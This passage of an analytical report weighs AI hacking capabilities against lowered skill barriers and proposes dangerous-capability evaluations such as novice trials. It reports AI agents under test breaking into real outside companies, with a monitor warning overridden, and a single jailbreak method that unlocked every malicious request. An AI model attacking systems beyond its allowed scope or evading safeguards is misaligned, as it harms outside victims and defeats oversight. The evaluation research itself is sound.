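Premise 4 is that the people and attempts added by easier setup cause more harm than AI's new abilities do. This was easier to defend a year ago. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, and that the first model to complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience had appeared only that year. Since then, AI systems have broken into a hardened practice network, weakened a proposed security standard, helped find critical flaws in software that most websites use, and hacked real companies during a test.

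These results are the strongest evidence that new capabilities are now the larger danger. Some support that view less than others, because skilled people could have done the same things with older tools, and hardly anyone outside the companies involved has been harmed.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no weak path for the attacker to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The AI models attacking the network had a connection to it and a goal, but no password or hints.

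Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 in model fees. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

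Besides setting up existing tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, devised new techniques, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks. So by the tool test, at least part of the attack was new.

The result of the expert test is less clear, because skilled people also break into important networks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took control of networks at two organisations that run essential services. A strong human team might also have got into Zero Energy, though not for $168. If so, the gain is mainly in cost and scale.

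The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody responded to alarms, AISI had switched off one Windows protection that didn't work well on simulated machines, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a stage. But the network lacked the careless users and forgotten machines that help real intruders.

The lack of human defenders may matter most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection was only one point higher, at 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The improvement in attacks is therefore most dangerous to organisations that have nobody monitoring their systems.

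OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. But AISI had switched off their safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. It also didn't measure how much the models would add to a human attacker's abilities.

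### A signature scheme, a web language and a real break-in

HAWK was a candidate standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halves its key strength. The resulting attack reduces the work of breaking the small version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break.

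The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model fees. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Two copies of the model produced the main idea together, after one of them had rejected it as unworkable.

Of the four results, this one comes closest to a capability gain, because experts had looked for weaknesses in HAWK and missed this one. But the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), it extends well-known tools, which the model applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. Experts sometimes break such candidates themselves, and they broke one with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. No product used HAWK, so nobody was harmed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed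 the attack and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published the attack.

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Anyone can read PHP's source code, and people have found serious flaws in it without AI, so experts could presumably have found these too. The flaws would be stronger evidence of a capability gain if they had survived years of careful human audits.

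News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reports that the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass attacks. In *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves*, todb (2026) counts the episode among that month's rare, unexpected "black swan" events. If criminals had found the flaws first, the episode could have been much worse.

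In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, another company, and an account on an unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but staff decided that the test could continue.

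Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Skilled people, and many unskilled ones, could have done that with older tools. The incident is worrying mainly because agents attacked outside companies during a test. It wasn't misuse in the sense used here, since nobody set out to cause harm, and the known damage was limited to the companies and account holders involved.

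### What attackers have been doing

None of these four results came from a criminal, so they are evidence of what attackers might soon do. Attackers' current use of AI looks much more ordinary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using ready-made harnesses, designed for security testing, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

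Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of the exploitation. The agents' advantage was that they worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failures and cost little to run.

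This is the best current evidence for premise 4. It also shows that easier setup endangers more than neglected websites, because one of these harnesses, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

However, the agency may be seeing a biased sample. These harnesses are easy to detect, so it would notice many of them before it noticed one careful intruder with a new technique. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in total attacks, because someone who switches from running scripts to running an agent adds only to the AI-assisted count. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reported that experts had not yet observed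 a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that software makers were finding.

### Ability without training

The people who gain most from easier setup may also be the least restrained. Schneier points out that any doctor could poison someone and any bridge engineer could blow up a bridge, yet such crimes are rare. He argues that the long process of learning a skill also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from an AI system skip that process, and they often don't belong to a profession whose rules they might respect.

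Some readers of Schneier's essay suggested another explanation, that long training also selects people. Impulsive people seldom complete ten years of study, and teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. The prediction is the same either way, because AI gives the ability to people who would not have finished the training, but the remedy may differ. If training mainly teaches restraint, somebody could try to teach it another way. If it mainly keeps dangerous people out, society would need a different filter, such as identity checks for using powerful models.

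Schneier's argument is less convincing for hacking than for medicine. Hackers need no licence, and many learn on forums where newcomers want the respect of people already breaking the law. A long apprenticeship there might weaken their restraint instead of building it. State hackers such as GTG-1002 are highly trained, and they attack because it is their job. A good test of the argument would compare how often trained and untrained people misuse the same ability. Anthropic's ban records don't allow that comparison, because they include only people who misused the ability.

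Even if Schneier is wrong about morals, a larger pool of capable people is a problem. Suppose 100,000 people can break into a company and one in 1,000 of them is willing to, which makes 100 attackers. If AI extends the ability to 10 million people who are equally willing, there will be 10,000 attackers. If the newcomers are ten times as willing, there will be nearly 100,000. These numbers are invented, but in both cases most of the increase happens without anyone becoming less moral.

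Another reader objected that we are safe mainly because most people don't want to kill, since anyone who really wants to can already find a way. This is a fair point about crimes that are already easy. But Holm and Sommestad reported eight successes in 1,223 attempts, which suggests that breaking into a server was not easy for beginners before AI. Some people who wanted to do it must have failed or not bothered.

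### Does a defence that stops one stop them all?

A commenter on the same essay argued that it doesn't matter if there are vastly more script kiddies than before, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This resembles Lohn's argument that copies of the same attack usually fail together. The commenter also accepted that if one can get in, the others probably can too.

The argument works for a defence that never changes, but real defences have lapses. Suppose a company accidentally exposes a password for one day a year. An attacker who checks the company on one random day in every 100 has a 1% chance of finding it. If a hundred such attackers choose their days independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. On any other day, the defences would have stopped all of them. The attackers are equally skilled and use the same method, but together they are much more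 dangerous than one.

The NCSC similarly warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Extra attackers add much less risk when a weakness is permanent and easy to find, because somebody has usually exploited it already, as Mirai's copycats found. Extra attackers therefore do the most harm to organisations that are usually secure but occasionally make mistakes, which probably describes most organisations with any security.

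### Many small losses or one large one

Whether all these extra attacks do more harm than new capabilities depends on how large the worst attacks are. Suppose easier setup adds 10,000 small incidents a year, each costing $20,000, for a total of $200 million a year. Suppose also that new capabilities raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion event from 10% to 40%. That 30-point increase adds $300 million a year on average.

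In this example, new capabilities do more harm, although they add an average of only 0.3 incidents a year. But the result is sensitive to the numbers, all of which are invented. If the yearly chance of the large event rises from 10% to 25% instead, new capabilities add only $150 million and easier setup does more harm. The size of the event matters just as much:

| Cost of the large event | Increase in its yearly chance that would match $200 million of small incidents |
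|---|---|
| $500 million | 40 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points |
| $5 billion | 4 percentage points |
| $20 billion | 1 percentage point |

A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $20 billion attack would add $200 million in expected harm, as much as all 10,000 small incidents combined, but nobody can estimate a change that small.

Counting incidents won't settle the question soon, because most years would pass without a large event whether the yearly chance of one is 10% or 40%. Someone who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 40% chance of being right after one quiet year. After five quiet years that falls to about 12%, but by then the models will have changed so much that the old estimate may be useless. Meanwhile, small incidents would show up clearly in the statistics every year, and people could easily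 mistake them for the whole problem.

The example favors the capability view because it assumes that easier setup doesn't change the chance of a large event. Mirai is a reason to doubt that assumption, since someone running largely unchanged copies of its code disrupted several of the world's biggest websites. The NCSC's chief has also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) links the danger to longstanding weaknesses left by "tech on the cheap". Exploiting such weaknesses doesn't necessarily require a new capability.

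If easier setup is responsible for 5 of the 30 percentage points, it accounts for $250 million of the added harm, as much as new capabilities do. If it is responsible for more than 5, it accounts for more of the added harm than new capabilities do. So even someone who is sure that large attacks account for most of the risk would need to know who carries them out and how.

Dollar figures also leave out much of the harm from fake sexual images, such as the distress of a 14-year-old who finds that classmates are sharing one. Most of the harm from these images comes from easier setup.

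### How discoveries reach beginners

New capabilities and lower setup barriers also affect each other, which makes it harder to say which does more harm. An expert or a capable model finds a flaw, somebody turns the finding into a tool, and people who could never have found the flaw use the tool. AI can spread the ability to find and exploit flaws as well as the exploits themselves.

New capabilities spread mainly through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

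Open models are also cheap to run. A long run on one of AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network. An attacker with hundreds of weak targets might choose the cheapest model over a more capable one.

A later comparison suggests that the gap between open and closed models has roughly held while their abilities have grown. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three better-protected practice networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. RAND's retest suggests that a novice might then need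 to do little more than install an agent and type in a goal.

A break-in by such a novice would count as a result of easier setup, because by then the model would be an existing tool. But it would also depend on a capability that didn't exist until 2026. Another invented example shows why the harm can't be divided neatly between easier setup and new capabilities. Ten experts each attack 100 targets and succeed 2% of the time, causing 20 incidents.

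| | Old success rate (2%) | New capability (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 20 incidents | 60 incidents |
| 10 experts and 90 novices with easy setup | 200 incidents | 600 incidents |

The new capability alone adds 40 incidents, and easier setup alone adds 180. Together they add 580. The remaining 360 happen only when both changes occur, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. This assumes that novices do as well as experts and that they don't all attack the same victims, but the same problem arises whenever a better method reaches more people. Premise 4 is therefore easiest to judge over a few months, before a new ability has had time to spread.

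### Defenders have setup work too

Defenders also have tools that they can't get working. A software update is usually free, but somebody has to install it, check that everything still works and fix anything that doesn't. Many organisations never do all this, which partly explains why only 26% of critical flaws in Verizon's data were fully fixed. A small company with no security staff is in much the same position as a novice attacker, and an agent could help it in the same way. The victims of the FortiGate campaign, for example, mostly needed to change a few settings.

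New capabilities help defenders too. HAWK's designers learned of its weakness before anyone relied on the scheme, and PHP's developers could fix the two flaws before mass attacks began. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand in one month. One of Schneier's commenters said that they had spent six months using AI to check a company's code and that this had made the code much harder to attack.

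But after a fix is written, organisations still have to install it. Another commenter pointed out that a software maker can spread the cost of AI over all its customers, whereas each customer has to pay to protect its own network. Fixes may therefore appear much faster than organisations install them. That could increase the danger for slow organisations, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw.

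Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous AI defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders. If a hospital's own agent crashes a server, patients may have to wait for treatment, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes it may have wasted an hour.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. During the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model against the attacking agent, but the model's safeguards interfered, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face instead used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

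OpenAI now gives defenders less restricted models through a dedicated programme. In tests described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the programme's lower tier uses a version of Sol that responded to only 2%, so defenders who need help with such work need access to the upper tier.

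AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Large companies with access to the best models can use those months to find and fix their weaknesses. Small organisations have the most to gain from help with setup, but many will probably not apply for special access. They may first get comparable help from an open model that attackers can download on the same day.

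## What dangerous-capability evaluations should measure

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has misused it. Most of the tests it runs to decide this measure the capability ceiling, which is the most difficult task the model can complete when experts have set everything up well. Scores on these tests can stay the same even if the skill floor falls and many more people become able to carry out attacks that experts could already manage.

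### What developers test now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes five kinds of test for hacking ability:

- Question sets test what a model knows about security, often through multiple choice.
- Hacking challenges are capture-the-flag exercises like RAND's.
- Cyber ranges are practice networks such as Zero Energy.
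- In red-team exercises, security experts probe the model themselves, looking for abilities that a fixed test would miss.
- Controlled trials measure uplift by comparing people with and without the model.

Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release.

OpenAI used several of these methods on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. The published results are for the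 version that OpenAI offers to approved defenders, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary product.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty and on practice networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI cautioned that its results for an earlier OpenAI model did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from it. Nobody was defending the networks in those tests or in the later test on Zero Energy.

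Some tests cover tool use, such as whether an agent can run commands or operate Metasploit. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically give the agent hacking tools and a harness to see the most it can do. Much of the work of choosing and installing tools is therefore done before the test begins. Developers also equip agents differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

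### Whose abilities the thresholds describe

Each large developer has published a framework with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that has reached the "High" threshold. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk from hacking in terms close to this report's two channels. AI could do harm by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the damage they can do. The thresholds cover the two channels less evenly. The table compares OpenAI's hacking thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

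| Developer and field | Who the user is | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significantly help them to get and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic: new types of chemical and biological weapon | A well-resourced team | Replace scarce, world-leading specialists |
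| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google: hacking | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI: hacking, High | Not specified | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
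| OpenAI: hacking, Critical | Nobody guiding the model, or somebody who gives it only a general goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

The thresholds for weapons mostly specify a kind of user, while these hacking thresholds mostly describe what the model can do. OpenAI has also promised to track whether models give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats, as quoted in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). This difference between weapons and hacking thresholds is nearly the reverse of what the evidence on setup would suggest, because AI can remove far more of a novice's work in hacking than in a laboratory.

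Some other companies do specify the hacker's skill level. Microsoft's highest threshold includes helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, and Amazon's concerns hackers with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Meta has a threshold for widespread economic damage from scams, which could cover many small losses as well as one large one.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's wording could miss a model that makes people much better at hacking without automating the work. The thresholds may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

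A threshold that specifies a novice still needs measurable conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks, some of which have since changed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A measurable threshold might be that at least 10% of people without security training can complete a given attack within a week, when hardly any could with older tools. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker.

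### Why experts can miss the skill floor

Suppose experts test two models, A and B, on a difficult attack, and each model succeeds in 80% of attempts. Model A needs a harness that takes specialists two weeks to build, while Model B works in an ordinary app. The experts' test gives both models the same score, even though perhaps 5% of novices who tried the same attack would succeed with A and 50% with B.

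A new model can also reduce the skill an attacker needs without making harder attacks possible. If it is better at repairing broken installations but no better at finding flaws, its score on the hardest tasks will not change. Scores on easier tasks may not show the improvement either, because models already do so well on them. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so a later model that makes such attacks easier for beginners cannot score higher than Astra.

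Experts can also overestimate what a novice would get, because they often test without safeguards, whereas a novice has to deal with refusals. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But safeguards may not stop novices for long. Digital Watch reports that AISI's testers found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. If someone published a method like that, novices who could never have found it might be able to copy it, as they copy exploits.

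### Comparing people with and without the model

The direct way to find the skill floor is to watch people with little skill try. Vaccaro and colleagues propose trials with at least three conditions: people with existing tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. They measure the model's effect with a ratio:

U = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it, U, the ratio of the second rate to the first, is 5. If experts go from 60% to 90%, U is only 1.5, although AI adds 30 successes per hundred experts and only 20 per hundred novices. Researchers should therefore report the difference between the rates as well as the ratio.

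When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have. But experts might already have that ability, in which case this report would not call it a capability gain. The ability may not even be new to novices, because if none of 20 novices succeeds without AI, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

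Testing an AI system both alone and with a user shows how much the user contributes. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time both by itself and with a novice, the novice may be doing little more than typing in a goal. However, somebody has to install the agent and write its instructions. If a researcher does that, the "AI alone" result includes expert setup work, which a test of the skill floor needs to measure.

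Vaccaro and colleagues argue that these trials should be larger than usual because overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest that a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take roughly 150 people split into two equal groups, but a rise from 1% to 5% would take more than 900. They also want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any effect is too small to matter, since a trial with too few people can easily find "no significant difference" even when the model has a real effect.

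The result also depends on which older tools the comparison group gets. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, although it also considers what other public models offer when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, five releases could each raise novices' success rate by five percentage points without any of them looking dangerous, for a total rise of 25 points. Comparing a model with the tools already on sale measures how much that release adds. Researchers could include both comparison groups.

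### Finding the step that still stops people

An overall success rate doesn't show where people get stuck. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin with records of real incidents and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They choose representative types of attack and look for the bottlenecks in each, the stages where attackers struggle most. They then design tests of whether AI reduces the time, effort or knowledge those stages require, or makes them easier to repeat on many targets.

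One measure the researchers suggest is how complex a prompt or configuration the user has to supply, which is close to a direct measure of setup work. Their own experiment didn't use it. Instead, they counted how many of 50 challenges an agent could solve. The agent ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, and solved 12. The researchers had already done some of the setup, since the harness included error handling to help the agent troubleshoot.

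A proposed single score for the savings across all stages, possibly a weighted average, could mislead. If AI cuts the cost of four stages by 90% and does nothing for a fifth that only experts can complete, the average saving with equal weights is 72%, but a novice still can't finish the attack.

A bottleneck test also misses any bottleneck its designers didn't list. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether a model can help plan attacks, find unknown flaws, write complex malware, move through a network, and attack a hardened target by itself. Getting an existing tool to run isn't among these tests, even though ready-made exploits nearly always failed in Holm and Sommestad's experiment.

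CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by a think tank in Washington, proposes measuring how far a particular person or group still is from being able to cause a particular harm. Each attacker begins with part of a ladder, made up of skills, money, equipment and access. AI adds some of the missing rungs. The harm becomes possible when the ladder reaches a gate, and the gate is higher for harms that are harder to bring about, whether or not they are worse. Evaluators would record:

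- the harmful outcome
- who is attempting it, and what they already have
- which bottleneck the model removes or weakens
- how the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise required changes
- which human interventions and physical obstacles remain
- whether the same ability helps defenders

The amount of help a model gives someone doesn't show how close they are to completing an attack. Suppose an attack has ten difficult steps, of which a novice can do two and an expert nine. An agent that does seven of the novice's missing steps and the expert's one has helped the novice far more, but only the expert can now complete the attack. If the next model can do one more step, the improvement will look small, but every novice will be able to complete the attack too.

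Real steps are not easy to count, and CSIS gives no unit for measuring distance. Its proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a measure, because it makes evaluators specify a user. It also calls for separate tests of novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model.

### From test scores to expected harm

None of these tests shows how many people would actually attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this for nine attack scenarios. In each, the expected yearly damage depends on four factors:

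damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how the factors would change if models could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They answered once, discussed their disagreements and answered again. Language models simulating experts provided estimates on a larger scale.

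AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The formula still helps separate the two channels. Easier setup mainly adds attackers and attempts, while new capabilities mainly raise the chance of success and the damage. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. If one expert expects 100 attackers and another expects 1,000, their damage estimates will differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else. The benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because a model would score the same whether its developer sold it as an app for beginners or as a service for programmers.

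### Measures aimed at setup

Four additions to existing tests would measure setup more directly. Researchers could often use harmless tasks, such as getting old scientific software to run, because a missing component causes similar problems in any program. They would need to check that success on these tasks predicts success on practice attacks.

Evaluations should measure the least skill needed to complete a task. Researchers would give the same task to people at several skill levels, from those who have never opened a terminal to working professionals, and report the lowest level at which, say, one person in ten succeeds. A single success isn't enough, because one beginner in a hundred may be lucky or have learned relevant skills from an unusual hobby. The participants should include people with no technical background, whom the experiments so far have mostly left out.

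Evaluations should measure how long people take to get a first working result. Timing should start when a person first sits down with the product, before installation, and end when an independent check confirms that the result works. Average times among those who finish would be as hard to interpret as they were in RAND's trial, so it is better to report the share of all participants with a working result after one hour, one day and one week.

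Observers should count how often the user still has to step in, and sort these interventions by the knowledge they require. Telling an agent to keep going requires no knowledge, while noticing that an exploit has stalled takes some experience. The count is useful only alongside the true success rate, because a novice may believe an agent's false report of success and not step in.

Evaluations should have novices use the version a customer would get, including its installer, default settings and safeguards. Researchers should repeat the test when the interface changes, even if the model doesn't. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when a model's capabilities stay the same. Google decides whether a later version needs a full new assessment mainly by checking the model for meaningful new capabilities or better performance, so a simpler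 app around the same model might not trigger one.

A developer can't test every harness that other people will build for its model. It could, however, test novices with the most popular public ones every few months, since attackers already use them.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose that researchers want to know why a new product helps novices more than last year's did. They randomly divide novices into four groups and give everyone the same practice attack and the same amount of time. The groups get either the old or the new model, and use it either through a chat window or through an agent. The success rates here are invented:

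| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 25% |
| New model | 15% | 60% |

Going from the old model with a chat interface to the new model with an agent interface raises success by 55 percentage points. Changing only the interface adds 20 points, and changing only the model adds 10. The other 25 appear only when both change. Perhaps the old model couldn't recover from its own errors as an agent, and the new model could recover but had no way to act in a chat window.

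This affects what a developer can expect from a safeguard. Removing the agent but keeping the new model would reduce users' success rate by 45 points, from 60% to 15%. Keeping the agent but reverting to the old model would reduce it by 35 points, to 25%. Those reductions add up to 80 points, more than the total gain of 55, because both include the 25 points that require the agent and the new model together. Someone could divide those 25 points equally, crediting the agent with 32.5 points of the gain and the model with 22.5, but the equal split would only be a convention.

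The choice of measure also affects the answer. The agent helps users of the old model slightly more by the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, since it multiplies their success rate by five and that of the new model's users by four. But it adds 20 successful attackers per hundred novices with the old model and 45 with the new one. The number of attackers matters more for estimating harm.

The experiment would need many people. With 100 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the joint effect of 25 points would run from about 10 to 40. With 40 in each group, it would run from about 1 to 49.

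The agent's effect may also include more than easier setup, since the agent could have written a new tool instead of repairing an old one. Researchers can check its records to see which it did. To find out whether the attack is new, they need a fifth group, made up of experts with existing tools and no AI. If 70% of the experts succeed, the product has lowered the skill needed for something people could already do. If none succeeds, despite a realistic budget and enough time, the result looks like a capability gain.

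### Are trials with novices worth the trouble?

Trials with people are slow. RAND's ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and models improved greatly during that time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from scoring 27% on a set of hacking challenges, with one released in August, to 76%, with one released in November. By the time researchers publish such a trial, few people may still be using the models it tested.

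Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to the help people get. Researchers could then predict a new model's effect from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction looks worrying. But a formula that uses only the model's scores would make the same prediction for both interfaces in the two-by-two experiment, where 15% of novices succeeded with the new model in one and 60% in the other. The formula would have to include the interface, and past trials can't show the effect of an interface that nobody has tried.

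Small, quick trials may work better if researchers are looking for large changes. If 12 of 20 novices succeed, the true rate probably lies between about 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 15% success rate with the same model in chat. Researchers could keep a set of unpublished tasks and a list of volunteers ready, so that a trial takes days instead of months. They would need new volunteers each time, because people who have done the tasks once are no longer quite novices. Aguirre and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial, recommend making studies of people using AI a standard part of assessments and developing shared benchmarks for them.

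A more serious objection is that agents may make human trials unnecessary. If an agent can complete an attack from a one-sentence goal, a novice using it should be able to as well, so testing the agent alone would show what novices can do. This objection has become much stronger since GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network without human help.

Expert tests of an agent working alone are a largely accurate guide to what novices could do with it when the agent completes the task in a version that novices could get. Failed tests are also informative, because if experts with a large budget can't get a model to do something, novices almost certainly can't either. Results between these two cases are harder to interpret. In the trial with experienced penetration testers, the agent working alone didn't reach the internal network, but most of the testers who directed it did. We can't tell from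 a test of the agent alone how many of those testers a novice could have replaced, or whether the novice would have got past the safeguards, picked a suitable target or recognised a false report of success. Giving a few novices the shipped product would answer most of these questions. If they do as well as the agent does by itself, their lack of skill no longer matters for that attack, and further trials of it would add little.

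Tests of novices can also miss rare catastrophes. If none of 100 novices completes an attack, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and 100,000 attempts at that rate would produce 3,000 successes. More importantly, the worst attack may come from a skilled group using a model ability that no novice would know how to apply. A trial of beginners would not have found the weakness in HAWK. Developers therefore still need experts to test the limits of what a model can do, without safeguards and with a generous budget.

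### Which test answers which question

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| What is the hardest attack anyone could carry out with the model? | Hacking challenges and practice networks, with experts free to build the best harness they can |
| Could people already do this? | The same tasks, given to experts with existing tools |
| How little skill does a user need? | A trial of people at several levels of skill, using the product as shipped |
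| What still stops the others? | Records of where each person got stuck, how long each stage took and when they had to step in |
| Did the model or the interface make the difference? | The two-by-two experiment |
| How much harm might follow? | A risk model, checked against data on real attacks |

Developers don't need to run all of these tests for every release. They could start with the experts' test, which most of them already run. If the experts fail at an attack, there is little reason to test whether novices can do it. If the experts succeed, a trial with 20 novices using the shipped product can show whether the attack still takes skill. The full two-by-two experiment is worth running mainly when a developer has to choose between restricting a model and restricting the agent built around it. A new installer or app needs only the novice trial, but it needs that trial even if the underlying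 model is a year old.
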